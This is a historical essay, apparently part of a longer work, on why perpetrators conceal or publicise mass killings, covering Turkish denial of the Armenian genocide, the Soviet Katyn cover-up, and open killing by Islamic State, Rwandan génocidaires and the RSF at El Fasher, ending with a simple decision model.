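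The leaders made small concessions. Enver pardoned seven condemned men in Smyrna when Morgenthau asked for it as a holiday present, and he eventually allowed some relief through missionaries. He had first refused the relief, saying that Armenians must never know they had a friend in the United States. He believed foreign sympathy encouraged them to rebel, so he could use protests on their behalf as another argument for the deportations.

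### The state tries its own leaders

For about two years after the war, the Ottoman state itself prosecuted the killing. The Allies were occupying Constantinople and preparing peace terms, and the new government hoped to win softer terms by punishing the CUP. A commission of inquiry collected documents from the provinces, including 42 telegrams from Ankara. Courts-martial then heard some 63 cases and published indictments and verdicts in the official gazette. They sentenced Talat, Enver, Şakir and Nazım to death, but all four had fled. The state hanged a few lesser officials, including Mehmed Kemal, who had run the district of Boğazlıyan.

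The Allied threat of 1915 had an effect only years later, once the empire had been defeated, and the effect did not last. Mustafa Kemal's nationalists, who rejected the peace terms, took over the capital in 1922, and the case files disappeared. The Armenian Patriarchate had been entitled to copies because it was a party to the trials. Its papers went through Marseilles and Manchester to Jerusalem, where Krikor Guerguerian, a priest who as a child had seen his parents murdered, photographed them. Akçam gained access to Guerguerian's archive in 2015.

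Turkish denial is difficult to treat as a single unbroken policy that began with the killers, because in 1919 Ottoman politicians debated the massacres in parliament and newspapers printed testimony from the trials. Many Turks did not dispute that the killings had happened but thought them justified. Mustafa Kemal said that year that the non-Muslims had brought their fate on themselves through separatism. In Stanley Cohen's terms, this is implicatory denial. Interpretive denial became state policy again only later.

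### Why the Turkish Republic denies genocide

Turkey accepts that many Armenians died. Its governments hold that the empire moved Armenians because Armenian groups had rebelled and helped the invading Russians, most notably at Van. They attribute the deaths to disease, hunger, bandits and fighting in which Muslims also died in large numbers, and deny any intention to destroy the Armenians as a people. They add that genocide is a legal finding for a court to make and that foreign parliaments should leave the history to historians. In 2005 Turkey proposed a joint commission of Turkish and Armenian historians.

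Parts of this account are true. Some Armenians fought for Russia, Armenian defenders held Van against Ottoman forces in the spring of 1915, and Russian and Armenian troops later killed tens of thousands of Muslims. These facts don't explain why the government deported women and children from towns far from the front, or why party officials were asking whether deportees had been exterminated. Most historians outside Turkey, and a growing number of Turkish historians, regard the killing as genocide.

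Scholars offer several explanations for why the policy has persisted, including national identity. The republic's founders included former CUP members, so calling the destruction of the Armenians a crime would place a crime at the beginning of the national story. The historian Erik-Jan Zürcher adds that Mustafa Kemal's movement relied on a coalition that included many people who had profited from the killing, so it could not risk breaking with the past. Armenian houses, land and businesses had helped to create a new Muslim middle class.

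Because of the property, the state also fears claims for compensation or territory, but this fear probably doesn't explain its denial by itself. In 2002 an independent legal opinion for the Turkish Armenian Reconciliation Commission found that the killings were genocide but that no legal consequences followed, because the Genocide Convention came later. Turkey still did not change its position. Domestic opinion may matter more. In a 2014 poll by the Turkish think tank EDAM, only 9 per cent of respondents thought their country should recognise the genocide, and decades of school textbooks and prosecutions for "insulting Turkishness" have helped to keep the figure low. A politician who recognised the genocide would lose votes and gain mainly foreign approval.

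For a long time, several of Turkey's allies avoided the word "genocide" because they wanted Turkish bases, trade or diplomatic help. This meant Turkey faced few consequences for denial.

### Recognition in 2025 and 2026

By mid-2026 about three dozen states had recognised the genocide. Uruguay was the first, in 1965. Both houses of the United States Congress recognised it in 2019 and President Biden did in 2021, though President Trump's commemorative message of April 2025 again left out the word "genocide".

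Israel's government had avoided the question for decades, but on 28 June 2026 its cabinet voted unanimously to recognise the Armenian genocide. Eichner (2026), in *Israeli government votes unanimously to recognize Armenian genocide*, attributes the delay to caution over ties with Turkey and Azerbaijan. The foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, who proposed recognition, called the historical facts indisputable, according to *Israel formally recognizes Armenian Genocide*, by the Armenian news agency PanARMENIAN. Israel National News' *Israeli Knesset recognizes Armenian genocide* (2026) reported that parliament also recognised the genocide two days after the cabinet vote. Turkey responded sharply and still rejects the label, as The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli gov't votes to recognize Armenian Genocide* notes. Armenia, which has been trying to normalise relations with Turkey since 2021, had not commented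 by the day after the cabinet vote.

Israel's relations with Turkey had become much worse by 2026, though the facts of the genocide had not changed. Syria's parliament likewise recognised the genocide in February 2020, when Syrian and Turkish forces were fighting each other. So third parties also consider how speaking out could hurt them, and a killer who expects this has less to fear from them.

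### What a successor's denial can show

The officials who now defend the Turkish position killed nobody, so their denial is evidence about present audiences, namely Turkish voters, courts, and foreign governments for whom genocide has become the worst accusation. Talat cannot have feared being accused of genocide, because the word did not yet exist.

The killers' regulations about ovens and pack animals remain in the archives, and defenders of the official view cite papers like these as proof of good intentions. Talat's circle may have written the regulations for later judges, or only to satisfy German diplomats that summer. Their usefulness a century later does not show which audience the writers had in mind.

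A state can also deny a crime without being ashamed of the criminals. The Turkish nationalists declared Mehmed Kemal a martyr and gave his family confiscated Armenian property. In 1943 Turkey brought Talat's remains home from Berlin, where an Armenian survivor had shot him in 1921, and buried them beside the Monument of Liberty in Istanbul.

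## How did the Soviet Union sustain its false account of Katyn?

The Soviet government blamed Germany for the Katyn massacre from April 1943 until April 1990. It faked an investigation, kept outsiders away from the files, and accused people who asked questions of helping the Nazis. Britain and the United States made this easier by playing down the evidence they had, because they needed the Red Army. Moscow aimed the lie mainly at states whose cooperation it wanted. But the secrecy began in 1940, before any foreign government was asking about the prisoners, and it did not save any of them.

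### The decision and the shootings

The Soviet Union occupied eastern Poland in September 1939 under its pact with Germany, and the NKVD put captured officers and policemen in three special camps. In March 1940 its head, Lavrenty Beria, recommended to Stalin that the NKVD shoot 25,700 Polish prisoners, according to The Irish Times' *Sordid, secret tale of papers proving Katyn killings were approved by Stalin*. Beria called them irredeemable enemies of Soviet power. NKVD tribunals were to condemn them without summoning them or presenting charges.

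The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, approved the proposal on 5 March. Stalin and three colleagues signed it, and someone noted in the margin that two more agreed. Gregory explains in *Scurrilous Provocation*, a chapter based on the Soviet files, that Stalin routinely implicated his colleagues in such decisions. Anyone who received the top-secret order had to return it within 24 hours.

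The shootings lasted from 3 April to 19 May. The NKVD used its own officers as executioners, since ordinary soldiers might have told their friends and relatives. Every few days the camp guards read out a list of names, told the men they were going west, and gave them food for the journey. Letters to the camps soon came back marked "addressee departed". The U.S. Department of State's *The Katyn Mass Graves*, an intelligence report of October 1951, reconstructs these events from survivors' accounts and from diaries the Germans said they had found on the bodies.

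This secrecy had no obvious foreign audience. Poland had lost its territory, Germany was the Soviet Union's partner, and the Western powers had no say in what happened in Soviet camps. Telling the prisoners they were going west kept them calm. The rest of the secrecy was largely routine. During the Great Terror of 1937–38, the NKVD had shot hundreds of thousands of people and hidden their graves, some of them in the Katyn forest. It also hid when they had died. The KGB, the NKVD's successor, was still dealing with these false records in December 1962, when its chairman, Vladimir Semichastny, sent the party leadership the proposal published as *Concealing Stalin-era execution dates*. An organisation that hid all its executions would have hidden those of the Polish prisoners too, whether or not Stalin worried about foreign opinion.

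### Stalin's answers to the Poles

After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, the Polish government in exile in London became Stalin's ally. Under an agreement of 30 July, General Władysław Anders began to raise an army from Poles on Soviet soil, but most of the officers he expected never arrived. Polish investigators later counted only 448 survivors among nearly 15,000 inmates of the three camps. The NKVD had transferred the survivors elsewhere, and several hundred of them reached Anders and helped him work out who was missing.

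The Polish ambassador asked Soviet officials about the officers in September and October, and asked Stalin in November. On 3 December the Polish prime minister, General Władysław Sikorski, raised the matter in the Kremlin. Stalin told him that the Soviet Union had released all the prisoners and that some might have escaped earlier, possibly to Manchuria.

This was a poor lie, since thousands of officers could hardly have crossed Siberia unnoticed. It also damaged the later Soviet version, in which the prisoners had been labouring near Smolensk when the German army captured them in the summer of 1941. If that had been true, Stalin could have told Sikorski so. He evidently had no story ready, which suggests that in 1940 nobody in Moscow expected to have to explain the killing.

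### The graves and the break with Poland

On 13 April 1943 German radio announced that troops had found the graves. Joseph Goebbels hoped the news would split the Allies, although his own government was burning the bodies of its victims. The Germans brought foreign doctors, Polish Red Cross workers and Allied prisoners of war to see the exhumations. The diaries found in the graves stopped in the spring of 1940, more than a year before German troops reached Smolensk.

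The Soviet government replied that the Germans themselves had shot the officers. On 17 April the Polish government asked the International Red Cross to investigate. Germany had also invited the Red Cross, and Moscow treated the coincidence as proof of a conspiracy. On 25 April Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, ended diplomatic relations in a note claiming "contact and accord" between Hitler and the Poles (Molotov 1943, *Text of Soviet Note to Polish Government*). He also complained that the Poles had not asked Moscow first, though they had been asking about the officers since 1941.

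The State Department's analysts thought Katyn was probably only a pretext for a break with Poland that Moscow had long planned, because the two governments were already quarrelling over their future border. *The circumstances of the Soviet Union's breaking off diplomatic relations with Poland*, a study of the two years before the break, reaches the same conclusion. Afterwards Stalin openly built up a group of Polish Communists, who became the core of Poland's post-war government. The false account therefore gave Stalin a way to get rid of an inconvenient ally as well as protecting the Soviet Union from blame, which makes the denial weaker evidence that he feared exposure.

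### How the Burdenko Commission made its evidence

The Red Army retook Smolensk in September 1943. Before any commission met, the NKVD destroyed the cemetery that the Polish Red Cross had laid out for the victims. In 1981 the CIA analyst Robert Poirier used German aerial reconnaissance photographs to show that the NKVD had bulldozed some of the graves and removed bodies. The CIA historian Fischer adds in *Stalin's Killing Field* that the photographs show that the ground changed before the Germans arrived but not during the occupation.

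In January 1944 Moscow appointed a commission under Nikolai Burdenko, a prominent surgeon. Its official name already blamed "German-Fascist" invaders, so any other verdict was very unlikely. Security officers under Vsevolod Merkulov, who as Beria's deputy had helped to organise the killing in 1940, had spent months fabricating evidence. They coached witnesses and planted papers on the bodies that were dated after the killing, including an unposted card of 20 June 1941. A peasant who had told the Germans about shootings in 1940 now said that the Gestapo had forced him to lie.

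The commission interviewed more than a hundred witnesses and examined exhumed bodies, which made its report look thorough. It concluded that the Germans had killed the prisoners in 1941. No foreign experts took part, but on 22 January Moscow brought foreign journalists to the site, along with Kathleen Harriman, the 25-year-old daughter of the American ambassador. She and the American journalists endorsed the findings, although she withdrew her endorsement before a congressional committee years later. The visit shows that Moscow was trying to persuade a foreign audience, since the Soviet public would have heard the same story without it.

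Soviet prosecutors then tried to have the Nuremberg tribunal confirm the commission's report. They included Katyn in the indictment of the leading Nazis, charging that the Germans had killed 11,000 Polish officers there in September 1941. German and Soviet witnesses gave contradictory testimony in July 1946. Fischer writes that the United States and Britain refused to support the charge and that the German lawyers promised an embarrassing defence. The prosecutors dropped the matter, and the judges left Katyn out of their verdict. In 1971 the Politburo nonetheless told its ambassador in London to say that the tribunal had found the Germans guilty of the massacre.

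### Why the Allies went along with the lie

On 23 April 1943 the Soviet ambassador to Britain, Ivan Maisky, took a letter from Stalin to Churchill's country house. Maisky (1943) reported to Moscow the next day that Churchill had promised to keep the British press quiet about the quarrel with the Poles. In the ambassador's presence Churchill also told his information minister to stop the Red Cross investigation. Churchill said he did not believe the German claims, but that even if they were true they would not change his attitude to Stalin, because he was interested above all in victory. Maisky suspected that Churchill had private doubts.

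Churchill's own papers agree with the ambassador's account, which matters because ambassadors have reason to report that meetings went well. On 28 April he wrote to his foreign secretary, "There is no use prowling morbidly round the three year old graves at Smolensk." Graves that were three years old in April 1943 dated from the spring of 1940, when the Soviet Union controlled the area. Churchill may only have been repeating the German date, but he was apparently not relying on the Soviet one.

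In May, Owen O'Malley, the British ambassador to the Polish government in exile, sent London a detailed report that pointed to Soviet guilt. *Germans find bodies at Katyn*, a history of the episode, quotes his admission that Britain had been "obliged to appear to distort" its normal moral judgement. Churchill sent the report to President Roosevelt. In a telegram to Churchill that June, quoted in the United States National Archives' account of Katyn, Roosevelt wrote that winning the war was the paramount objective and required unity.

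American officials suppressed their own evidence too. In 1944 George Earle, Roosevelt's envoy to the Balkans, concluded from information supplied by contacts in Bulgaria and Romania that the Soviet Union was guilty. Roosevelt rejected the finding and ordered him in writing not to publish it. Colonel John Van Vliet, one of the prisoners of war whom the Germans had taken to Katyn, came to the same conclusion. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that American prisoners had already sent home coded messages about Soviet guilt. Van Vliet wrote a report after his release in 1945, but an intelligence general, Clayton Bissell, suppressed it. Bissell later explained that the United States still needed Soviet forces to defeat Japan.

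The Soviet account therefore gave Churchill and Roosevelt an official answer to offer their citizens, even if they did not believe it themselves. They needed one because the public could have caused more trouble than either leader wanted. Churchill told Maisky that he could manage the British public but was worried about the United States, which had six Polish daily newspapers, many Polish voters, 33 million Catholics and an election coming. If Maisky's report is accurate, Moscow learned within two weeks of the German broadcast that its main allies would help it avoid a scandal.

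After the wartime alliance had broken down, a US House committee under Ray Madden investigated the killings. It heard 81 witnesses in 1951 and 1952 and found unanimously that the NKVD had killed the officers. It recommended taking the case to the International Court of Justice, but after Stalin died and the Korean War ended, few politicians in Washington wanted to press it. The British government was still cautious in June 1989, when a minister told the House of Lords that there was strong circumstantial evidence of Soviet responsibility "but no proof" (Hansard, 1989).

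### Shelepin's note

In March 1959 Alexander Shelepin, head of the KGB, wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about the files on the shootings and gave the number of dead as 21,857. The NKVD had shot 4,421 of them in the Katyn forest. The others it shot were 3,820 prisoners from the camp at Starobelsk, 6,311 from the camp at Ostashkov, and 7,305 from other camps and prisons.

Shelepin proposed destroying the individual files of the dead. He wrote that the files had no operational or historical value, and that some unforeseen incident might expose the operation, with undesirable consequences for the state. He added that the Burdenko Commission's conclusions had become firmly established in international public opinion. He was wrong about the United States, where the Madden Committee had reached the opposite conclusion seven years before.

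Shelepin's note helps explain why the secrecy had lasted. Nineteen years after the victims died, he wanted to destroy the evidence because he feared what foreigners would think of the Soviet state and what they might do about it. He was not worried about a revolt or a trial. Nor was he using the false account to spare his own feelings or Khrushchev's, since he wrote plainly that the state had shot these people.

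It is uncertain whether Khrushchev agreed. Gregory writes that the leadership never adopted the proposal. A longer account from the Hoover Institution, an American research institute that holds copies of the Soviet papers, assumes that the KGB destroyed the individual files, which have never surfaced. Shelepin had recommended keeping a few central documents, and the decision of 5 March 1940, with Stalin's signature at the top, survived in the party's most secret archive. It gave every leader who read it proof of the crime.

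For most of the next three decades the Politburo dealt with Katyn only when foreigners brought it up. In 1971 it sent its ambassador to protest against a BBC film and a new book. In September 1972 it complained about plans for a Katyn memorial in Kensington, in central London. The borough council withdrew its approval for the memorial after the Foreign Office intervened. The British writer Brian Crozier, in an article for the Hoover Institution, attributes that intervention to Soviet pressure. Supporters built the memorial in 1976 in a cemetery on the outskirts of London. That year the Politburo told the KGB to warn Western ruling circles, through unofficial channels, that further accusations would worsen international relations.

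The Soviet Union may also have tried to confuse visitors. In 1969 it opened a national war memorial at Khatyn, one of more than 9,000 Belorussian villages the Germans had destroyed. German troops and their helpers really had killed 149 people there, but the village's name in English is almost the same as Katyn's. President Nixon toured the memorial in 1974 at his hosts' insistence. Many people believe Moscow picked the village for its name, which is plausible, though no document proves it.

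In Poland the authorities relied on force, since few people believed the Soviet account. Censors banned the subject, and when families asked to have the victims declared dead, courts recorded false dates of death, in 1941 or later. In 1981 the Solidarity movement put up a memorial in Warsaw inscribed "Katyn, 1940". The date implied Soviet guilt, because German troops did not reach Katyn until 1941, and the police took the memorial away.

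### Why Moscow confessed in 1990

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, at first tried to satisfy the Poles without admitting anything. In 1987 he agreed to a joint commission of historians, but the Soviet members were not allowed to question the official version. In 1988 his Politburo proposed a monument at Katyn to Polish officers and 500 Soviet prisoners whom the Germans had supposedly shot there. The Burdenko Commission had invented the 500 prisoners.

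Meanwhile the lie was doing more political damage. Poland's Communist leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, was losing support to Solidarity, and Soviet denials helped his opponents. In February 1989 Poland's official press published a wartime Red Cross report that blamed the Soviet Union, according to The Press' *Inscription to be changed* (1989). In March the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and two other senior officials advised Gorbachev that it might be wise to say what had happened and who was responsible, reasoning that this "would cause less damage than the current course of doing nothing".

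In April 1989, six Soviet officials suggested announcing a "careful verification" of the facts before Jaruzelski's next visit to Moscow. In their memo, *On the Question of Katyn*, Sukharev, Kryuchkov and colleagues (1989) explained that the issue was harming relations with Poland. They recommended limited honesty because they expected it to do less harm than continued denial. They also wrote that nobody yet knew what had happened to the officers who had not died at Katyn, although four days earlier two party officials had signed for the secret file that contained the answer.

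The final pressure on the government came from Soviet historians, who found NKVD transport records and lists of "departing" prisoners in archives the government had opened to them. By February 1990 they were preparing to publish. A memo to Gorbachev that month warned that the government could no longer plausibly claim to have found nothing. It proposed blaming Beria and Merkulov, whom Stalin's successors had executed in 1953, and telling the Poles that no direct order had been found.

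Gorbachev took this advice. On 13 April 1990 the state news agency TASS announced that Beria and his subordinates were directly responsible for "one of the gravest crimes of Stalinism". It put the number of dead at about 15,000, more than 6,000 too low. Gorbachev told Jaruzelski, now Poland's president, that the documents had recently turned up in a place where almost nobody had thought to look. In the *Record of Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and Wojciech Jaruzelski (1990)*, Jaruzelski thanks him for helping the Poles who wanted friendship with the Soviet Union, and says they could now blame the people truly guilty.

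The partial confession protected the Politburo, which had ordered the killing, and the later leaders who had kept up the lie. Gorbachev held on to the order of 5 March 1940 until December 1991, when he gave it to Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, just before the Soviet Union dissolved. The fullest disclosure came from Yeltsin, who could embarrass a rival with it. He waited until October 1992 to send Poland a copy. By then he was publicly fighting Gorbachev and the Communist Party, which was on trial in Russia's Constitutional Court. *Gorbachev Tied to Massacre Cover-Up*, in The Moscow Times, reports that Yeltsin's spokesman used the release to accuse Gorbachev of having known the truth since April 1989.

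### Doubt and denial in Russia since 1992

The new openness lasted only a few years. In 1993 experts appointed by Russia's military prosecutors confirmed that the NKVD had killed the officers. In January 1996 the Russian parliament's bookshop began selling a book that again blamed the Germans. In September 1998 Russia's procurator general demanded that Poland investigate the deaths of Soviet soldiers in Polish camps after the war of 1919–21, and suggested that the deaths were genocide. Many of these prisoners had died, mostly of disease, but he raised the matter officially only after Poland had pressed Russia about Katyn for years.

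The military prosecutors closed their investigation in 2004. In March 2005 they announced that NKVD tribunals had decided to shoot 14,542 prisoners but that they could confirm only 1,803 deaths. They rejected the charge of genocide, declined to name the guilty, and kept about two-thirds of the evidence secret. The gap between the two figures encouraged people who denied Soviet guilt, because it seemed to allow for the Germans having killed more than 12,000 of the prisoners. Russian newspapers printed articles blaming the Germans in late 2007 and early 2008, though there is no evidence that the Kremlin ordered them.

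Relations between Poland and Russia improved briefly in 2010. That April a plane carrying Poland's president, Lech Kaczyński, to a ceremony at Katyn crashed near Smolensk, killing everyone on board. On 26 November the Duma, Russia's lower house of parliament, declared that Stalin and other Soviet leaders had ordered the massacre. The Hoover Institution contrasts this with the earlier evasions of Vladimir Putin's government. The declaration went further than Gorbachev had in 1990, but historians had known everything in it since 1992.

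Russian officials have since gone back to casting doubt on Soviet guilt. In May 2020 activists in Tver, where the NKVD had shot the prisoners from Ostashkov, took plaques to the victims down from a building after prosecutors claimed there was no proof that the shootings had happened there. In June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Polish flag disappeared from the memorial at Katyn, and the mayor of Smolensk defended its removal. In *The Katyn Deception* (April 2025), Polejowski, the deputy head of Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, reports that much of the prosecutors' evidence was still secret, as was their final decision. In August 2026 the German historian Klaus Gestwa called Russia's actions at Katyn a "perfidious" manipulation of the past, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Niemiecki historyk oburzony tym, jak Putin potraktował Katyń* (2026).

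The main audience for this newer denial is probably the Russian public. The denial cannot be an attempt to hide the evidence, because anyone can read the order with Stalin's signature, and deniers have to call it a forgery. It also does little to win over other governments. Gorbachev's advisers warned him in 1989 that Polish demands for the truth implied that the Soviet Union was no better than Nazi Germany. Many Russians take pride in the victory of 1945, and a government that relies on this pride has reason to keep Katyn in doubt.

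## Why do some killers publicise what they do?

Some killers publicise their acts because an audience they depend on rewards them for it. Islamic State released films of its killings, a radio station in Rwanda urged listeners to kill, and fighters in the Sudanese city of El Fasher filmed themselves shooting captives. The simplest form of the argument from concealment cannot explain these cases because it rests on the assumption that an audience can only discourage killing. Yet all of these killers cared about observers, and those in Rwanda and Sudan hid from some people what they showed to others.

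### Islamic State's films

In May 2014 Islamic State, a jihadist group fighting in Iraq and Syria, released an hour-long film of its men hunting down and shooting Iraqi soldiers. The film also showed the group sparing men who repented of serving the government. In June the group took Mosul, Iraq's second city, from a much larger garrison, most of which fled. Days later it shot hundreds of captured air force recruits near Tikrit and posted photographs. It claimed to have killed 1,700, far more than outside investigators could confirm at the time. Unlike a government hiding a massacre, Islamic State wanted the count to be high.

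The films helped mainly where soldiers could run away or change sides, because a soldier who expects to die if captured may otherwise fight harder. It is uncertain how much the films contributed at Mosul, because the garrison also had poor commanders and far fewer men than its official strength.

The group also wanted recruits, and tens of thousands of foreigners joined it. The killings made it look powerful and put it in the news around the world. But much of what it published showed battles, markets and clinics, so it is hard to tell how many recruits came because of the violence.

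The publicity also had drawbacks for Islamic State. In August 2014 the group released a film of the murder of James Foley, an American journalist, with a demand that the United States stop its air strikes. The United States extended the strikes to Syria the following month, but the group went on releasing such films. It had little left to lose from a worse reputation abroad, because it lived largely on oil, taxes and extortion, no foreign government openly supported it, and it was already at war with most of its neighbours.

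Its predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, had received advice to be more discreet. In a 2005 letter that American officials made public, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, told the Iraqi branch that ordinary Muslims would never accept films of hostages being beheaded. He suggested shooting captives instead. The Iraqi branch called the letter a fake, though most researchers accept it. Zawahiri wanted popular support across the Muslim world and cared how the killings looked to that public, but his advice would not have saved any hostages.

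### Open killing in Rwanda

The organisers of the Rwandan genocide needed many people to take part, which was hard to arrange in secret. Martin describes strong pressure in provinces and villages to join the killing, with opportunities to loot as an incentive. The radio station RTLM treated all Tutsi as members of the rebel army that the government was fighting. The government had arranged for RTLM to be nominally private so that the government could spread hatred through it without having to answer for doing so.

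Killing in front of neighbours probably also bound the participants together. A man whose neighbours saw him kill cannot easily claim later that he took no part, and he shares the other killers' interest in silence. Himmler told his listeners at Posen about the murder of the Jews for a similar reason, but taking part in a killing binds people more tightly than hearing about it.

The same organisers hid a good deal from outsiders. They trained the militias far from the capital, Kigali, to disguise their own role. During massacres somebody cut the telephone wires, and survivors could not leave the area. These last two measures would have kept the news from foreigners, but they would also have stopped victims from calling for help, so they are ambiguous evidence. RTLM's silence is clearer evidence, because in the first weeks it did not report the atrocities it was encouraging.

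In May, when the government was seeking French support, an RTLM broadcast recorded by the historian Alison Des Forges told listeners that France was ready to help again but that no more bodies should be visible on the roads. The killing continued, and Western governments had made it easier to keep out of sight. Martin writes that American officials avoided seeking information so that they could plausibly deny knowing, and that governments with satellite pictures refused to give them to the United Nations peacekeepers.

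### How the accused described themselves

The United Nations set up a tribunal for Rwanda in November 1994, and many of the accused testified in their own defence. In *Techniques of Neutralization and Identity Work Among Accused Genocide Perpetrators*, Bryant, Schimke and colleagues analysed more than 10,000 pages of testimony from 27 of them. All 27 were men, and many had been politicians, officers or wealthy businessmen. The researchers counted how often each defendant used one of the "techniques of neutralization", the excuses and justifications that, according to criminologists, offenders use to protect their self-image.

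| What the defendant did | Average uses per day of testimony |
| --- | --- |
| Appealed to his good character or good deeds | 6.84 |
| Attacked his accusers | 3.12 |
| Denied responsibility | 1.81 |
| Presented himself or his group as a victim | 1.48 |
| Appealed to higher loyalties, such as orders | 0.30 |
| Denied that anyone came to harm in a particular incident | 0.13 |
| Blamed the victims | 0.09 |

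Many defendants said they had sheltered Tutsi or called for peace. They used the word "war" 8.56 times a day and "genocide" 0.65 times. None denied that mass violence had taken place or argued that Tutsi were less than human, although killers in 1994 had called them snakes and dogs.

The tribunal's judges often reduced sentences for defendants who had helped victims, which gave defendants a reason to testify this way. Bryant and colleagues reply that appeals to good character were most common in the earlier trials, and infer that the men were also protecting their identities. This reply is weak because any defendant could guess that having saved lives would help him. Three men made such claims far more often than the rest, which raised the averages a lot. Some of the claims may also be true, since the tribunal acquitted eight of the 27 defendants.

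Still, none of the defendants tried to impress foreign judges with the language that had won approval in Rwanda in 1994. This suggests that they were responding to a different audience, though they may also have changed their minds.

### El Fasher, October 2025

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that grew out of Darfur's Janjaweed militias, have been fighting Sudan's army since April 2023. They besieged El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, for 18 months. On 17 August 2025 an RSF member released a video of a commander known as Abu Lulu asking an unarmed man about his tribe and then shooting him, according to Sudan Tribune's *Outrage after video appears to show Sudan RSF fighter executing civilian* (2025). Political parties and human rights groups condemned it, but Abu Lulu was still killing civilians on camera when El Fasher fell two months later.

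The RSF took El Fasher on 26 October. UN News' *‘Like a scene out of a horror movie’* (2026) reports that its fighters fired heavy weapons that day into a crowd of about 1,000 people sheltering in a university dormitory, killing around 500. In one video described in Human Rights Watch's *Mass Atrocities in Captured Darfur City* (2025), a fighter tells a wounded man begging for his life that he will have no mercy, and shoots him five times. Middle East Eye's *RSF fighters film themselves massacring Sudanese fleeing el-Fasher* reports that the RSF itself published some of the assault footage.

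Status among comrades explains much of the filming. On TikTok, Abu Lulu boasted of having killed 2,000 people and said he had lost count. Some RSF supporters called him a hero, while others urged him to stop filming, according to Al Jazeera's *Arrest of ‘Abu Lulu’ does little to distance RSF from Sudan massacre* (2025). Megatrends Afrika's *The Weaponization of Social Media in Sudan’s War* reports that people who host livestreams with fighters also gain status.

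The RSF's leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, had other audiences to consider, because the RSF had announced its own government in July 2025 and wanted to look respectable. After an international outcry he acknowledged violations, and on 29 October he promised to arrest any soldier or officer who had committed a crime. The next day the RSF released a video of Abu Lulu in handcuffs, and its spokesman denied that Abu Lulu belonged to the force. However, in UN Geneva's *HRC*, a press conference of February 2026, members of the United Nations Fact-Finding Mission for Sudan explained that they treated RSF leaders' public endorsement of the violence as evidence that it was an organised operation.

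### The bodies and the death toll

Researchers at Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab compared satellite images of el-Fasher and found 150 clusters of objects consistent with human remains that had appeared between 26 October and 1 November. By 28 November, 108 of the clusters had changed in size, and 57 of those were no longer visible, according to Middle East Eye's *Sudan's RSF conducting campaign to cover up mass atrocities in el-Fasher*. The researchers concluded that the RSF was burying, burning and removing bodies to destroy evidence.

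The researchers saw vehicles of types the RSF uses near at least 31 clusters, though satellite images cannot show who gave an order. Any force holding a city has sanitary reasons to remove corpses, but Dabanga's *Yale lab ‘confirms RSF mass killings and cover-up in El Fasher’* reports that the researchers saw no new graves in one cemetery where about 90 burial mounds had appeared in the weeks before the city fell. So the dead were not simply receiving ordinary burials there. The fighters had already put the massacre online, so clearing the bodies could no longer hide it, but it could still hide how many people had died.

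The estimates differ by a factor of ten. The United Nations human rights office documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days, at least 4,400 inside the city and over 1,600 on the roads out. This breakdown is based on interviews with over 140 victims and witnesses, according to allAfrica. The office said the full toll for the offensive was "undoubtedly significantly higher". Darfur's governor, Minni Minnawi, told Oborne that 27,000 people had died in three days, in *Darfur governor Minni Minnawi says RSF killed 27,000 Sudanese*. An academic gave British members of parliament a "low estimate" of 60,000 killed over three weeks at a private briefing, according to The Irish Times' *At least 60,000 murdered in Sudanese city, which resembles ‘a slaughterhouse’* (2025). Nathaniel Raymond, who directs the Yale lab, told DW that around 70,000 people were presumed dead or missing.

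These figures cover different periods, and the highest includes missing people, some of whom may be in RSF prisons. The United Nations figure is the best-documented minimum. Investigators cannot narrow the range much without access to the city.

### What happened to the man who filmed himself

Nine sources told Reuters that Abu Lulu was fighting for the RSF again, and two of them had seen him on the battlefield in March, according to *Commander who was filmed killing civilians in Sudan is back in combat* (Levinson, Ramadane and Paravicini, May 2026). RSF officers had reportedly asked for him because he was good for morale. An RSF commander and a relative of Abu Lulu said that the RSF had released him on condition that he not film or be filmed. The RSF insists that he has never left prison and will stand trial.

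If the sources are right, the condition banning cameras shows what the RSF's leaders cared about. They wanted the support of fighters who admired Abu Lulu, one of whom had declared on video "we are all 1,000 Abu Lulus", and they wanted to avoid another scandal abroad. The ban served both aims but did nothing to protect prisoners from him.

The fighters' videos have become evidence against their superiors. Levinson and colleagues measured shadows and matched locations to place the RSF's highest-ranking commander in North Darfur within 40 metres of two filmed executions, in the same two-hour window. Amnesty International analysed nine videos showing one commander executing civilians, another torturing detainees and a third ordering torture, according to Musambi's *Rights group accuses three paramilitary commanders of war crimes in Sudan* (2026). In July the Fact-Finding Mission's second report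 on El-Fasher found that the atrocities bore the markers of genocide, according to allAfrica's *'El Obeid Must Not Become the Next Crime Scene' Warn UN Investigators* (2026). Arab News' *BBC investigation claims systematic RSF attacks on El-Fasher’s hospitals* (2026) reports that a BBC investigation in October found evidence of at least 43 attacks on the city's hospitals between May 2024 and October 2025, and that the RSF denies the allegations.

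Hemedti himself has faced few consequences for any of this. A year after the massacre, the only sanctions on him were those the Biden administration had imposed before it, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). In a video his administration published in July 2026, he told his fighters to consider themselves "unleashed", according to AFP's *Sudan RSF leader 'unleashes' fighters after army gains in Kordofan* (2026).

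### When an audience approves

The decision model used earlier needs only one more term to cover these cases. Let R be what an approving audience gives the killer once it learns of the killing, whether recruits, obedience or praise. Open killing is then worth B + R − A. Hidden killing is worth B − c − p(A − R), because a secret that gets out reaches admirers as well as critics. Hiding is the better choice only if

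A − R > c/(1 − p).

With the earlier values, B = 10, c = 4 and p = 0.2, and a penalty A of 9, hidden killing is worth 4.2 to the government and open killing is worth 1 if nobody approves, so the government hides. If approval is worth 6, open killing is worth 7 and hidden killing 5.4, so the government kills openly, even though it fears the penalty as much as before. A government that kills openly may therefore still have something to fear from observers, as long as approval offsets enough of the penalty.

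The killer would do better still by showing the killing only to admirers. If that also reduced the value by 4 and carried a 20 per cent risk of a leak to critics, the value would be 10.2. Himmler came close to this when he spoke to closed meetings of officers. Phones make it much harder to limit the audience to admirers, and at a 90 per cent risk of a leak the value falls to 3.9, well below that of open killing.

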